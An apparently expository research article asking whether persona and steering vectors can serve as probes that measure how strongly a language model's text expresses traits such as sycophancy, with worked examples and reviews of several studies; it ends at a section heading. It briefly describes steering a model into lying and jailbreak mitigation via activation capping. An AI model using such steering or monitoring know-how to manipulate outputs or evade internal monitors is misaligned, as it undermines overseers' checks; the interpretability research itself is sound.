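# Using a steering direction as a probe: do projection scores measure how strongly a trait is expressed?

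## How can one direction both steer a model and score a text?

A projection score is a number that researchers use to estimate how strongly a text expresses a trait, such as sycophancy (agreeing with the user whatever the facts), empathy or malice. They get it by comparing a language model's internal state, as the model processes the text, with a fixed direction that stands for the trait. Adding the same direction to the internal state while the model writes shifts the output towards the trait, which is why it is usually called a steering direction. A direction that steers the model well may or may not measure the trait well.

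### Activations, directions and two operations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to the layer's input. The running sum is called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is the activation, written h, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

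To find the direction for a trait, researchers build a contrast set of paired groups of texts, one showing the trait and the other not. They run both groups through the model, average the activations within each group, and subtract the average for the texts without the trait from the average for the texts with it.

v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

This difference of means is the usual steering direction. The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common, such as topic or length, and leaves what separates them. If only the trait separates them, v represents only the trait. Otherwise v includes the other differences too. The framing, meaning the wording of the prompts that produce the two groups, can matter a great deal. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports a scaling study in which changing one framing moved a correlation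 from +0.94 to −0.82.

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) gives the unit vector v̂, which has the same direction as v but length 1. Steering and scoring both use v̂.

Steering: h becomes h + αv̂

Projection score: s = v̂·h

Steering adds the direction, scaled by α, while the model generates text. Scoring takes the dot product of h and v̂ and changes nothing in the model. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the length of the part of h that lies along v̂, with a minus sign if that part points the other way. A direction used only for scoring is called a probe. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) writes the same formula as a·b/‖b‖ and presents an interface that shows people such scores while they design a chatbot.

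The two formulas are tied together by a line of algebra. Since v̂·v̂ = 1,

v̂·(h + αv̂) = v̂·h + α

so steering with strength α raises the projection score at that layer by exactly α. This holds for every direction, including a random one, and so it is no evidence that the score measures anything. What the algebra leaves open is whether the part of h along v̂ rises and falls with the trait in ordinary texts, when nobody is steering.

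The units of α differ between papers, so a steering strength of 2 in one paper can be a much stronger push than a strength of 2 in another. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, add multiples of the raw v, up to 2.5 times. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, multiply the unit vector by the average size of an activation at that layer, so their coefficient is a fraction of a typical activation.

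### An example in three dimensions

Suppose a model's activations had only three entries. The texts with the trait average (4, 2, 1) and the others average (1, 2, 5). Then

v = (4, 2, 1) − (1, 2, 5) = (3, 0, −4)

The length of v is √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5, so v̂ = (0.6, 0, −0.8). Now a new text comes in with the activation (3, 7, 2). Its score is

0.6 × 3 + 0 × 7 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.2

To interpret the score of 0.2, a user needs the two group averages, which are 1.6 (with the trait) and −3.4 (without). The gap between them is 5, which is the length of v, as it always is when v is a difference of means. The new text scores 3.6 above the lower average, so it lies 3.6/5 = 72% of the way from the second group's average to the first's. This position does not by itself justify calling the text "72% sycophantic". Converting projections to the 0 to 100 scale on which people rate traits takes further assumptions.

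The new text's second entry, 7, is far from anything in the contrast set, where both groups averaged 2. This doesn't affect the score, because v's second entry is zero. A text can therefore be very different from all the texts used to compute the direction and still get an ordinary score.

Zero has no special meaning either. A text that scored −0.5 would be on the trait's side of the midpoint (−0.9), 58% of the way towards the trait group. Karny and colleagues treat positive scores as expression of a trait and negative scores as expression of its opposite. In this example, that rule would misclassify every text that scored between −0.9 and 0.

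Steering the new text's activation with α = 2 adds (1.2, 0, −1.6) and gives (4.2, 7, 0.4), which scores 2.2, higher than the average text with the trait. We can't tell from these three numbers whether the model would now write something sycophantic; that would have to be tested.

### Where the double use came from

Using one vector to both read and steer a model goes back at least to Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*. They showed a model pairs of inputs that differed in a concept, took the differences between the activations, and kept the first principal component, the direction along which those differences vary most. They called it a reading vector and scored new inputs by their dot product with it. For honesty, they made the pairs by instructing the model to be honest or dishonest about true statements, and the vector separated held-out honest and dishonest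 examples with over 90% accuracy. They built a lie detector by summing the scores over the middle 20 layers at each token and flipping the sign. Then they added the same honesty vectors to the activations of a model instructed to lie, and it produced true statements. Subtracting the vectors made a model that had been answering honestly lie. They also warned, as later work has not always done, that a direction that reads a concept well may fail to control it.

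Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) instead set out to steer a model in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which later papers often cite as "Rimsky et al." Their contrast set consisted of multiple-choice questions, each appearing twice, once with the answer letter that matched the behaviour and once with the other letter. They computed the steering vector as the difference in mean activations between the two versions at the answer letter, the only token that differed. Adding the vector at every position after the user's prompt changed Llama 2 Chat's answers on behaviours such as refusal, sycophancy and hallucination.

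They used the vectors to score text only afterwards, colouring each token of a response by its cosine similarity to the vector. In a reply to a request for help with hacking a friend's Instagram account, "I cannot help" scored positive for refusal and the words describing the hack scored negative. They concluded that the dot product "corresponds intuitively with how much of the behavior is 'present' in that token". This is most or all of the claim that projection scores measure how strongly a trait is expressed. At this stage, the claim was supported only by two coloured transcripts and the researchers' own intuition, without independent ratings of the tokens.

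In 2025, Chen and colleagues extended the method to character traits with persona vectors. As Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the procedure, a researcher writes one prompt that elicits the trait and one that suppresses it, and has the model answer questions under both. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researcher discards the weak answers. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two remaining sets, averaged over the tokens the model generated. Moskvoretskii and colleagues list steering as one use of the vector, along with two that use it for measurement, which are monitoring a model during fine-tuning and filtering unsafe training data.

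Zeng and colleagues say that the field treats persona vectors as sliders, and they propose to treat them as a diagnostic instrument instead. To diagnose, they steer a model and have a judge rate its output on each trait. The term "diagnostic instrument" could be misread to mean that they diagnose by projecting texts onto the vector.

In the work of Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, the two uses meet in one formula. Their axis is the mean activation of a model answering as its ordinary assistant self, minus the mean over responses in which it fully played other characters, drawn from a list of 275 roles. They project conversations onto the axis to see when a model drifts out of its usual persona, and they intervene with what they call activation capping:

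h becomes h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0)

With v at unit length, the formula compares the projection v·h with a floor τ and, if the projection falls short, adds just enough of v to reach the floor. In the example above, the new text projects at 0.2, so a floor of 1 would add 0.8v̂. An activation already above the floor stays as it is. Plain steering adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already there, which *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) counts among the main limitations of contrastive activation addition. Capping works only if the projection is accurate at least near the floor, and Lu and colleagues used it to cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without loss on their capability benchmarks. This is decent evidence that the projection is useful as a trigger, though that is a much less demanding use than measuring how strongly a trait is expressed.

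### The choices behind a score

The formula for a projection score leaves several choices open, including which layer to use. Each layer has its own v. Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors for the same behaviour are similar in neighbouring layers and less similar in distant ones. In Llama 2 7B Chat, activations for refusing and complying answers formed visible clusters at layer 10 but not at layer 9, so a probe applied one layer too early may detect little.

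How a layer is chosen matters as much as which layer it is. Panickssery and colleagues chose for steering. They tried every layer and kept those where adding or subtracting the vector most changed the answers to held-out questions. These were layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one. Karny and colleagues wanted a layer for reading, so they had another model write system prompts (the standing instructions that configure a chatbot) that asked for a trait at levels from 1 to 5. They chose the layer where the scores best fitted a straight line through those levels, which was layer 20 in a small Llama model. But the level requested of the prompt writer may differ from the level the chatbot then shows. Lu and colleagues used different layers for the two tasks, reading at the middle layer and capping at later ones, layers 46 to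 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B. Anyone using an existing persona vector at its "best layer" should check whether that layer was chosen for steering or for reading.

Scores from different layers also lack a common scale, because activations grow as they pass through the model. A score of 5 at layer 10 can't be compared directly with a 5 at layer 30.

The next step is pooling, because a text has many tokens and the user wants one number. One option is to read only the last token of the prompt, which takes little compute and works before the model has written anything. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) collects activations there because self-attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, lets each token draw on everything before it. For persona vectors, averaging over the response is more common. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes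 a prompt average, a response average and a last-prompt-token version, and uses the response average in its experiments. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that response averages gave stronger persona signals than prompt tokens did. Zou and colleagues used the last token for concepts present in an input, but collected every token of the response for things the model does, such as lying, because the model has to engage in the behavior anew with each token.

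A third possibility is the maximum over tokens. Imagine a reply of 100 tokens in which 5 tokens of flattery score 3 and the other 95 score −3. The average is −2.7, which looks like a reply without the trait. The maximum is 3. If one sycophantic phrase is enough to make a reply sycophantic, the maximum is closer to what the user wants, but it comes at a price: longer texts get more chances at a high value, and a single odd token can fix the score. An indicator for immorality that Zou and colleagues built became active over the words "use the gun" in harmless output. An average would dilute such a token, whereas a maximum could consist of nothing else. (For averages, incidentally, the order of operations makes no difference. The mean of the token scores equals the score of the mean activation.)

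Then there is the choice between the raw projection and the cosine. Cosine similarity divides the projection by the length of h as well, so it measures the angle between the activation and the direction and always lies between −1 and 1. This looks like harmless tidying. In the three-dimensional example it changes the picture:

| Activation | Raw projection | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trait average (4, 2, 1) | 1.6 | 0.35 |
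| Other average (1, 2, 5) | −3.4 | −0.62 |
| New text (3, 7, 2) | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| New text with its second entry at 0 (3, 0, 2) | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The new text lies 67% of the way to the trait group by cosine, instead of 72%. The last two rows have the same raw score, but their cosines differ by a factor of two, even though the only change is in an entry unrelated to the trait. This happens because the cosine divides by the activation's length, which depends on every entry. The raw projection avoids this problem, but it grows in proportion when every entry of the activation is scaled up, whether or not the text expresses more of the trait. Neither measure is right in general, and raw projections reported in one paper cannot be compared directly with cosines reported in another.

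The last choice is the baseline. If a user subtracts the same baseline activation b from every text, every raw score drops by the same amount, v̂·b. The order of the texts stays as it was, and only zero moves. With the midpoint of the two groups as baseline, the new text in the example scores 1.1 and the group averages score 2.5 and −2.5, so that the sign at last means something: it tells which average is nearer. (For cosines even the order can change, since subtraction alters the length of each activation.)

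Researchers set zero in different places. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) subtracts the mean over all the personas it studied, so zero depends on which personas are included. If many were villains, an ordinary assistant would appear unusually virtuous. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation* uses the model's behaviour under a neutral prompt as zero. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) compares each persona's replies with those of a neutral "person" persona to the same 200 people seeking support. This matched baseline cancels the effect of a seeker's message when it raises or lowers the scores of all replies equally. Unlike a common baseline, it can also change how individual texts rank.

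### Whose text is it?

The same formula applies to texts of very different origin, and the score changes its meaning with them.

The simplest case is scoring the model's own responses. Lu and colleagues average the activations over the tokens of each of the model's turns in a conversation and project the average onto their axis. A projection score should be most likely to work here, because the activations come from the process that produced the text and the contrast set for a persona vector also consists of the model's own responses.

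Karny and colleagues use the score as a forecast, computed before any response exists, because their users want to know how a chatbot will behave before they talk to it. The researchers build the vector from averages over response tokens but apply it to the final token of the system prompt, a position that contributed nothing to v. Shorter prompts got scores of greater magnitude than longer ones with equivalent content, and the scores were stable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. The researchers suspect that averaging over more tokens adds noise, but this doesn't fit well with their description of the score as read at one token. The need for punctuation is easier to understand, since if the score depends entirely on the final token, it matters whether that token is a full stop.

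The third case is text the model didn't write, such as user messages, training data and the output of other models. Here the researcher feeds the finished text through the model and records the activations. It is less clear in this case whether the score describes how far the model itself has moved towards the trait or how the model represents the writer. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives a little evidence for the second reading. It followed a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B drifts into another persona, once with activation capping and once without. During the model's own turns, capping held it to the assistant persona. During the user's turns, the projections on the Assistant Axis were nearly identical in the two runs, as if the axis then tracked the user instead of the model's current persona. This is one conversation with one model, and the paper presents it as preliminary. Still, anyone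 who filters training data by projection should probably treat the score as describing how the model represents the writer.

Sometimes it seems to make little difference which model wrote the text. Lu and colleagues took responses written by the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 27B and ran them through the base version, and the main axes of variation between personas came out nearly the same. But this result is about directions, and the scores along a direction can shift even when the direction carries over from one model to another.

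### Three claims about the score

A study's conclusions can depend on whether projection scores measure the traits they are named for. Karny and colleagues asked 80 people to design a chatbot and predict its traits, compared the predictions with the projection scores, and concluded that people misjudged eleven of fifteen traits. This conclusion assumes the scores are accurate. If they aren't, some of the error attributed to people comes from the scores.

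"The score measures sycophancy" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often passes as evidence for all.

The weakest version of the claim is that the score detects the trait, meaning that texts with the trait tend to score higher than texts without it. The standard measure of detection is the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the trait scores higher than a random text without it. It ranges from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation.

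A stronger claim is that the score ranks texts by how strongly they express the trait. Checking this requires a graded standard, usually a judge score from 0 to 100. A score can detect a trait without ranking texts by degree. Suppose four replies have judge scores of 10, 20, 80 and 90 and projection scores of −3.0, −3.5, 1.8 and 1.2. The projection separates the low pair from the high pair perfectly (AUROC = 1), and its overall correlation with the judge scores is 0.97. Yet within each pair, the more sycophantic reply has the lower projection. If the low pair came from a prompt asking for candour and the high pair from a prompt asking for flattery, the projection would have detected which prompt was used but not how sycophantic each reply was. The within-condition correlation reveals this problem because it compares only texts produced under the same prompt.

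The third claim is that the score responds only to the trait. Any other attribute that moves it, such as topic or writing style, is a nuisance. In the earlier example with v = (3, 0, −4), suppose that the first entry of an activation tracks sycophancy, the third tracks formality, and the sycophantic texts in the contrast set were all informal. Sycophancy then accounts for 1.8 of the gap of 5 between the groups, and formality for the other 3.2. The score separates the groups perfectly on texts like those in the contrast set. But a formal sycophantic text at (4, 2, 5) scores −1.6, while an informal candid text at (1, 2, 1) scores −0.2, so the score wrongly ranks the candid text as more sycophantic.

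An AUROC computed on similar texts would not reveal this, so *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) measures the two properties separately. It computes the AUROC for the target trait, then measures how well the same score separates texts by the nuisance when the target is held fixed. In this second test, an AUROC above or below 0.5 counts as leakage. The paper also edits texts so that only the nuisance changes, and compares the resulting change in score with the gap that the trait itself produces.

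## Is the direction that steers best also the one that reads best?

On the evidence so far, the direction that steers best is usually not the one that reads best, although most steering methods assume that it is. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) states this assumption explicitly: the size of a projection reflects the strength of the concept, so one direction can both detect the concept and change it. But a probe has to distinguish texts with the trait from texts without it despite everything else that varies between them, while a steering direction only has to change the model's output. How far the best directions for the two jobs differ depends on how activations scatter within each group of the contrast set, and the difference of means ignores this scatter.

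### Deriving the best direction for reading

Write Δμ for the difference of means (the v of the previous section) and Σ for the within-class covariance. This matrix holds the variance of each entry of the activations around its own group's average, together with the covariances between entries. When a user scores texts with a direction w, the averages of the two groups lie w·Δμ apart, and the scores within each group have variance wᵀΣw. The separation d′ expresses the gap in standard deviations:

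d′ = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw)

If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with this variance, d′ determines the AUROC. Draw one text with the trait and one without. The difference between their scores has mean w·Δμ and variance 2wᵀΣw, so the probability that it is positive is

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The best probe is the w with the largest d′. Setting the derivative of (d′)² to zero gives

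Σw = [wᵀΣw / (w·Δμ)] Δμ

The factor in square brackets is a single number, and making w longer or shorter changes neither d′ nor the AUROC. The best direction for reading is therefore

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Statisticians call this the Fisher discriminant. If the entries of the activations are uncorrelated, it divides each entry of Δμ by that entry's variance, so noisy entries count for less.

Suppose activations have two entries, with Δμ = (2, 1), within-class variances of 16 and 0.25, and no covariance. The group means differ more in the first entry, but texts from the same group also vary far more in that entry.

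| Direction | Weights | Gap between groups | Standard deviation within a group | d′ | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | (2, 1) | 5 | 8.02 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Fisher discriminant | (0.125, 4) | 4.25 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 0.93 |

The difference of means gives its larger weight to the noisy entry, and the noise is much larger than the gap. The Fisher discriminant puts almost all of its weight on the low-noise entry. The two directions are about 62 degrees apart.

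In the same example, adding (2, 1) turns the average activation without the trait into the average activation with it. A push of length 1.06 along the Fisher discriminant moves the activation by only (0.03, 1.06), but it raises the discriminant's score by 4.25, the full gap between the groups. The activation now scores the same as an average text with the trait, although its first entry, where the groups differ most, has barely changed. If the later layers of the model rely on the first entry, this push barely affects the output. If they rely on the second, the discriminant is the better steering direction, because it gets the same effect from a push less than half as long. The geometry allows either outcome, so finding out which direction steers better takes experiments.

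### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers had met the same problem earlier. They train classifiers to tell two mental states apart from recordings at many sensors. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained why it can be badly wrong to assume that the mental process happens at the sensors with large weights. They distinguished a filter, the list of weights that extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which gives the strength of the signal at each sensor.

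Suppose one sensor records the signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the heartbeat sensor contains no signal. In another example, the average recordings for two conditions differ at only one sensor, but the best filter puts twice as much weight on the other. That weight cancels noise the sensors share and raises the correlation between score and condition from 0.83 to 0.92. Because a filter can put large weights on sensors that don't record the signal, a surgeon who used those weights to locate a brain function might cut in the wrong place.

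Multiplying a filter by the covariance of the data gives its pattern, up to scale. For the Fisher discriminant, the filter is Σ⁻¹Δμ and the pattern is the difference of means, Δμ. In the two-dimensional example, multiplying the entries of (0.125, 4) by the variances 16 and 0.25 gives back (2, 1). Haufe and colleagues use the covariance of all the data instead of the within-class covariance used here, which changes the length of the result but not its direction. The filter and the pattern point the same way if activations vary equally in all directions. Haufe and colleagues note that in brain recordings, even the weaker condition that sensors be uncorrelated hardly ever holds.

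For language models, the distinction suggests measuring a trait with the filter and steering along the pattern. This is only tentative, because Haufe and colleagues assume that some source generates the recordings, which gives its pattern a physical meaning. By contrast, Δμ is only an average difference between two groups of texts, including any nuisances. Filters are also limited, since they can suppress only the nuisances that varied in their contrast set.

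### One direction in two coordinate systems

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that the reading direction and the steering direction are two forms of the same thing. In its last step, a language model takes the dot product of a vector for the context with a vector for each possible next word, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities. Park and colleagues define one direction for a concept among the word vectors and another among the context vectors, and they prove that the first corresponds to probing and the second to steering. They connect the two directions with the causal inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. They choose this rule so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical number, lie at right angles.

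*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates this as a change of coordinates. An invertible matrix A multiplies the word vectors (after a constant shift), and its inverse transpose multiplies the context vectors. The model's predictions stay exactly as they were. In the new coordinates, a concept has a single direction u. Back in the ordinary coordinates of the context vectors, reading with u means reading with A⁻¹u, and adding u means adding Aᵀu. Hence

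steering direction = AᵀA × reading direction

This has the same form as the rule for turning a filter into a pattern, with AᵀA in place of the covariance. In the two-dimensional example, A can be the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 0.5. The shared direction is then u = (0.5, 2), the reading direction is (0.125, 4), and the steering direction is (2, 1).

The example borrows only the algebra from Park and colleagues. They derive their matrix from a requirement about independent concepts, not from the scatter of texts. Their account also concerns the vectors at the very end of the model, whereas persona vectors usually come from the middle. The evidence for their account may be weaker than it looks, too. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum post, objects that the right angles they observed appear practically everywhere, even between concepts where the theory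 doesn't predict them.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a probe to a representation a "type mismatch". A probe is like a price list and a representation is like a shopping basket. Multiplying prices by quantities and summing gives the bill, but adding prices to quantities makes no sense. Their alternative, dual steering, converts the context vector into an average of the word vectors, weighted by the model's next-word probabilities, then adds the probe and converts back. For a small push, this amounts to multiplying the probe by a matrix before adding it, although the matrix depends on the context. They prove that, given an exact probe, dual steering reaches a chosen probe score with the least change to the model's next-word probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When they steered a small Gemma model from "maintain"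 towards "maintains", ordinary addition raised the probability of unrelated words such as "to" along the way, and dual steering did not.

They treat a difference of means differently, as something one can add, because the average difference between contexts like "he is the" and "she is the" is already a displacement. This fits the advice to read with the filter and push along the pattern, but it doesn't show how much a user loses by ignoring that advice.

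### A test along a whole family of directions

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the loss. Earlier comparisons had pitted one trained probe against the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker instead built a continuous family of directions that runs from the Fisher discriminant to Δμ:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix, and they scale each w_λ to length 1. When λ is tiny, Σ dominates and w_λ is close to the Fisher discriminant. As λ grows, Σ matters less and w_λ turns toward Δμ. They also needed λ because they had fewer texts than each activation has entries, which leaves their estimate of Σ without an inverse. For the same reason, the low end of their family isn't quite the Fisher discriminant. They state λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry.

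In the two-dimensional example, τ is 8.125, and the direction at λ = τ has an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for the difference of means and 0.93 for the discriminant. The smallest λ reads best in this example because Σ is known. When researchers have to estimate Σ from a limited number of texts, a moderate λ keeps the direction from relying too heavily on a bad estimate.

They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, at one layer slightly before the middle of each model. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. They applied the probe to the last token of each text. They then steered with the same directions on held-out material and measured how much this shifted the model towards the true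 answer over the most likely false one, or, for sentiment, towards words like "great" over words like "terrible" after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

A stronger push increases side effects as well as the intended effect, which can make a poor steering direction look good. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured how much each push changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences, and compared all directions at strengths that changed those predictions by the same small amount. The table gives ranges over the three models, with steering effects relative to the difference of means.

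| Measure | Best direction for reading | Best direction for steering | Difference of means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC, both concepts | 0.96–0.98 | in between | 0.60–0.89 |
| Steering effect, truthfulness | 0.21–0.64 | 1.01–1.10 | 1 |
| Steering effect, sentiment | 0.99–1.11 | 1.27–1.56 | 1 |

In all six combinations of model and concept, reading peaked near λ = τ, while steering peaked closer to the difference of means (Δμ), at λ between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the best probe had only between a fifth and two thirds of the steering effect of Δμ. No direction beat Δμ by the 10% that the researchers had required in advance.

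In Gemma, the most extreme case, the difference of means steers behaviour but barely separates true from false answers (AUROC 0.596) or positive from negative reviews (0.631). Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of that vector that neither carries information about the concept nor affects behaviour. This is a problem for work with persona vectors, which usually measures a trait by projecting activations onto the difference of means.

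To explain why the best probe steers truthfulness so weakly, Sadeghi and Becker tried a simple calculation that assumes only the part of a push along Δμ changes the model's behaviour. Directions at the probe end of the family have a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and they can push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard within the limit on side effects. The calculation correctly located the best steering region in all six cases. But it underestimated steering near the probe end in Gemma and for sentiment, so some of the push at right angles to Δμ probably matters there too.

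The order of the two peaks held under several variations. At ten depths in each model, the best steering region lay further towards Δμ than the best reading region in 59 of 60 cases, although the two regions overlapped in four of these. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the difference of means didn't steer truthfulness at all. The order also held when the researchers rotated the activations instead of adding to them, in the four cases where rotation could reach the same side effect.

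### The sentiment exception

For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% better. Taken alone, this would suggest that a good probe is also a good steering direction for some concepts.

But reading and steering used different texts. The probe scored the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt was the first 24 words plus the phrase "Overall, the experience was". Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with the same text in both roles. The direction at λ = τ had steered sentiment 76 to 100% as strongly as Δμ, but now steered it only 22 to 54% as strongly. The advantage of an intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. So the exception came largely from the mismatch between texts.

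The matched texts also produced the opposite exception, which the paper discusses less. For truthfulness, matching meant dropping an instruction that had preceded the steering questions. In Gemma, this cut the effect of the difference of means (Δμ) from 0.56 to 0.19, and the direction at λ = τ then steered 1.3 times as strongly as Δμ. The best probe therefore does not always steer truthfulness badly, even in these three models. The peaks for reading and steering still came in the same order in all six combinations.

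The roles were harder to tell apart with a third concept, "unknown", which meant that none of the model's six attempts at a factual question was correct. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards this concept and counted how often the models switched to "I don't know" on questions where they had previously given unstable wrong answers. In Llama, the difference of means raised this rate by 44 percentage points and the probe raised it by 32. The increases were 30 and 28 points in Qwen, and 18 points with either direction in Gemma.

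The study provides only limited evidence about trait scores. None of its three concepts is a character trait, and all its labels are binary, so its AUROCs don't measure how well a direction ranks texts by how strongly they express a concept. The researchers computed and tested the truthfulness directions on the same benchmark, though on different questions. They also computed their probes from a formula, and probes trained in the usual way may behave differently.

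### Carrying a direction to another model

A direction computed in one model is meaningless in another, because the models' activations have different coordinates and often a different number of entries. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between each pair of models on 12,800 neutral texts, without any concept labels. They then needed one rule for transferring probes between models and a different rule for transferring steering directions.

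A steering direction is a displacement, so the map from model A to model B can be applied to it directly. A probe is a recipe for scoring A's activations. To use it on an activation of B, one first has to map that activation back to A:

w_A·(M h_B) = (Mᵀw_A)·h_B

where M is the map from B to A. The probe for B is therefore Mᵀw_A.

Using the right rule made a large difference. Probes transferred to Gemma with the probe rule kept 86 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probe, but they kept at most 17% with the steering rule. Gemma's difference of means had almost no steering effect in Llama and Qwen when transferred with the probe rule, but it had 62 to 81% of the effect of their own differences of means when transferred with the steering rule. I think this is the paper's clearest evidence that probes and steering directions are different kinds of object.

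Probes also transferred better than steering directions, each under its own rule. A transferred probe kept 81 to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC. The transferred difference of means kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect, less than the probe kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. AUROC slightly overstates how well the probes transferred, because a probe near the ceiling can lose a lot of separation before its AUROC drops much. Measured by d′, the probes kept 65 to 79%, more than the difference of means kept in 9 of 12 comparisons.

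This is at best a tendency, because nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the categories the researchers had fixed in advance, and all twelve involve the same three models. The maps also fitted the concept texts much less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect. Still, anyone who borrows a persona vector from one model to score texts with another should carry it over as a probe.

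### Why AxBench found the difference of means a good detector

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, reached a much more favorable conclusion about the difference of means. They compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They measured detection by AUROC. For steering, a judge model rated each response from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. They scored steering by the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

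| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Trained linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Both studies found that the difference of means steers better than a trained probe, and in AxBench it steers more than twice as well. They disagree about how well it reads. In AxBench, it detects concepts as well as the trained probe does, but Sadeghi and Becker found it far behind the best probe.

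Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the concepts tested. A text about the Golden Gate Bridge differs from an unrelated text in many words, whereas a true and a false answer to the same question may differ in one. A larger gap between the groups reduces the disadvantage of using the difference of means. If Δμ in the two-dimensional example were four times as long, with the same scatter, its AUROC would rise from 0.67 to 0.96, and the discriminant's would rise from 0.93 to almost 1. The word-count classifier supports this explanation, because it reaches 0.914 without using activations, which leaves little room for a better direction to improve the score.

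The data may have helped too. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote the 72 training texts that contained it, while the Gemma model under test wrote the 72 that didn't. A direction computed from these groups can pick up differences between the two models' writing along with the concept. Wu and colleagues partly guarded against this by adding harder test texts, in which GPT-4o mini used a related word in a different sense.

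The studies also differ in which tokens they use. AxBench computes its directions from every token of the training texts and combines the token scores into one score per text, whereas Sadeghi and Becker read only the last token. AxBench's method section gives the maximum as the rule for combining scores, but its results section gives the mean. If AxBench used the mean, averaging would have cancelled some of the noise that varies from token to token, and the difference of means handles noise badly. Sadeghi and Becker, who take AxBench's rule to be the maximum, tested both rules against their own last-token reading. The maximum lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10, and the mean changed it by less than 0.02 either way. For the maximum, however, they reused directions computed at the last token. They also compared only the best direction under each rule, so their test doesn't show whether averaging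 would make the difference of means perform well.

Persona vectors resemble both settings. Their contrast sets come from opposite prompts and they average over whole responses, which resembles AxBench and should make the difference of means look good. Comparing two responses to the same prompt is more like comparing two answers to a TruthfulQA question, where the scatter could easily hide a difference in the trait. Neither study set out to test character traits, so this is a guess.

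ReFT-r1 gives some hope that one direction can do both tasks well. Wu and colleagues trained its single direction to detect the concept and steer towards it at the same time. It came close to the top in detection and beat every other steering vector at steering by a wide margin, though its detection score fell to 0.869 at the later layer of the larger model. Sadeghi and Becker found no direction that was best at both tasks, but they searched only along one path between two formulas, and a better compromise may lie off that path.

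Later work has mostly debated AxBench's poor results for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn without labels to break activations into many recurring features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims in its full title that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, and it uses AxBench's ratings on Gemma 2 9B. This debate is about which method steers best, so it has no direct bearing on how well a difference of means works as a probe.

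## Do projection scores follow what the model does?

When a prompt or a conversation changes a model's behaviour a lot, projection scores usually move in the expected direction. Their correlations with later behaviour have been moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52 in the largest study. It is much less clear whether the scores add information beyond what is in the prompt and the reply, because researchers have rarely compared the scores with a judge that reads both.

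### How conversations move a model along the Assistant Axis

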